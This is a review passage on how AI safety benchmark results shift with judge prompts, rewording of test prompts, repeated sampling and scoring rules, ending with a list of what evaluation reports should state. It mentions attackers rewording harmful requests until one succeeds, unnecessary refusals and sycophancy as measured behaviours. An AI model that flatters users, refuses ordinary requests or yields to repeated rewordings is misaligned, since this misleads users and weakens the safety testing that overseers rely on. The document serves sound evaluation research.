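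The evidence about instructions given to LLM judges is more direct. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compares 12 prompts for one judge, a Claude Sonnet model. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. With a limit of 20%, the model would have passed or failed depending on the judge's prompt. Four of the six models tested had ranges of more than 13 percentage points, and most of the variation came from rewording the prompt while keeping its structure.

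Agreement between judges also depends on what they are judging. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two judges from different developers agreed closely on whether a model had refused a harmless request, such as how to kill a Python process. They agreed much less on whether an answer was harmful, especially when it combined a warning with partial help. Outside safety testing, a judge's prompt can also affect how models rank. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that, on a test of factual answers, the ranking of four models changed in 43.3% of comparisons between judge prompts.

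Fewer studies examine changes to the test prompts themselves. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that benchmarks of unnecessary refusals mostly test each request in isolation, so they can't show whether a small rewording would turn an answer into a refusal. In mid-2026, a five-day training project reworded prompts from tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in 26 ways and tried them on 14 models. The participants warned that their data were noisy and found no consistent pattern across tests and models. On sycophancy, however, rewording changed most models' scores by more than repeating the original prompt did. The project used only two or three original prompts per test, so this result justifies a larger experiment but doesn't provide a usable estimate of the effect.

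The best summary depends on the risk. For unnecessary refusals, the average over ordinary phrasings reasonably measures the inconvenience to users. For a dangerous ability, a low score in one format may only mean that the format suited the model badly, so the tester should look for the format in which the model scores highest. For harmful requests, an average can be falsely reassuring because an attacker can keep trying. If each new wording has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore want safety testers to state how many attempts the attacker gets.

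A model can refuse a prompt once and give a harmful answer to the same prompt the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that testing with a single response per prompt misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least three responses per prompt.

Developers publish many of their safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic averaged most of the coding scores in its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 over five trials, and took competitors' scores from their own cards. Repeated trials reduce sampling noise, but they don't show how scores would change with another prompt, and different companies may have used different prompts. In the card's safety section, Anthropic reports some worse responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and says that changes to the claude.ai system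 prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message, largely fixed the problem. The improvement depends on those instructions, so a company that uses the model without them should test it separately.

### What a report should state

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments on draft guidance, describes consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge. The results above support a short list of things to report:

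- The exact template, any solved examples and the sampling settings. Changing "the" to "a" moved one model's accuracy from 3% to 78%.
- The scoring rule and the share of replies it could not read. Hua and colleagues found that much of the variation between templates disappeared when an LLM judge scored the answers.
- The number of prompts, how the tester chose them, and the average and a low quantile of the scores. The original wording alone put Jo and Wilson's estimates off by up to 15 points.
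- The difference between models in each format, with its uncertainty. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark papers in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures the novelty of models' outputs, is a good example to follow. It repeats the test with five other wordings and gives the rank correlation and the average change in score for all 15 pairs of wordings.
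- For a best-format score, the number of formats tried for each model and the result on new items. In Du and colleagues' experiment, two samples of 200 questions agreed on the best prompt at most 30% of the time.
- The number of responses per prompt, since one response misclassified 7.6% of prompts in a test of refusals.
- For a safety threshold, the judge, its full prompt and the result with other reasonable judge prompts. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful answers nearly tripled between the most lenient judge prompt and the strictest.
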